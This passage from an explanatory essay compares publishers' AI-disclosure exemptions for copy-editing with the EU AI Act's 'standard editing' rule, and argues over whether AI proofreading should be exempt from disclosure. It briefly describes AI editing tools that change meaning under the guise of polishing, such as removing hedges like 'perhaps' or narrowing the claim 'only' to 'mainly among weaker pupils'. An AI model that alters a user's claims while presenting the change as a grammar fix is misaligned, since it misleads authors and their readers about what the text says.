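Many publishers ask researchers to disclose their use of AI but make an exception for language correction. In 2025, Springer Nature did not require authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", which it defined as improving the readability and style of human-written text and correcting errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. Elsevier exempted only basic checks of things like grammar and spelling. The engineering association IEEE generally did not require authors to disclose editing and grammar improvement,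 but still recommended it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asked authors to describe AI writing assistance in the acknowledgements.

These policies therefore differ most over polishing. Under Springer Nature's policy, the phone-ban researcher could reasonably have treated the AI's change from "only" to "mainly among weaker pupils" as a style improvement and not declared it. Elsevier's exemption for basic checks would not clearly have covered the change.

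### "Standard editing" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, but places the duty on the companies that provide AI systems. Article 50(2) requires them to mark AI-generated or manipulated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts AI that assists with "standard editing", and AI that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example with small changes to grammar, readability or format. Under the guidelines, an edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects "its meaning, style or intent". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

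| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Minor polishing that keeps the substance, meaning, style and message | Paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Other substantial alterations |

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

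The European Commission's test depends on what an edit did, whereas publishers mostly ask what kind of help the author used. The EU rule should therefore be better at catching a "grammar" edit that reverses a conclusion. But chatbots handle both minor and substantial edits, and the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is substantial. Companies can't have a person check every edit, so they may end up marking text according to the button the user pressed, which would leave a grammar edit that deletes "perhaps" unmarked.

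The mark also does little to help the person using the AI. The phone-ban researcher already knows that an AI wrote her summaries, and the mark doesn't show what they left out. Her readers would find the mark only if they ran the text through a detection tool.

Article 50(4) separately requires organisations and professionals to disclose when an AI has generated or manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If the researcher checks her own AI-edited report and her institute takes responsibility for it, readers may never learn that AI was used. The exemption relies on human review to catch unwanted changes, but people in the experiments on altered answers often failed to catch them.

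### Should AI copy-editing be exempt?

The practical case for an exemption is that almost everyone would otherwise have to disclose something. Most new biomedical papers show signs of AI writing or editing, so readers would learn very little from a standard sentence disclosing it. Authors also don't have to report punctuation corrections made by a colleague or a human copy editor.

An exemption is also fairer to people writing in a second language. A native English speaker may need no help, and a well-connected researcher can ask a fluent colleague, but someone with neither advantage may depend on AI to write clear English. If reviewers think less of papers that mention AI, a disclosure rule would penalise that person for a difficulty unrelated to the research.

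One argument against exempting AI proofreading from disclosure is that an author's intentions don't determine what the AI changes. A writer who asks for a grammar check may get back a different conclusion and, in good faith, declare nothing. Exemptions that cover style and tone are especially hard to defend, because the strength of a claim often depends on the small words that an AI removes to make a sentence flow.

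Disclosure is a weak remedy for this, however. The sentence "we used AI to improve the language" doesn't show readers which claims became stronger, and general notices about AI bias have a poor record of changing how people respond. It seems reasonable to ask for more than disclosure when an AI has polished the text, but to exempt the correction of clear errors. A publisher could ask authors to keep the draft from before the AI edited it and to confirm that they have compared the two versions. This would help second-language writers as much as anyone, since they may find it hardest to notice slight changes of meaning in English. No publisher appears to have tested whether asking for this confirmation helps authors catch more of the changes.

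Policies on copy-editing also don't cover the use of AI to choose which papers an author reads. Researchers who write systematic reviews already report the databases and search terms they used. Other authors could add a sentence naming the AI search tool, the date and the question they asked it. Readers could then see whether the author had asked for one-sided evidence, such as "evidence that phones harm learning", although they couldn't always reproduce the search because AI answers vary.
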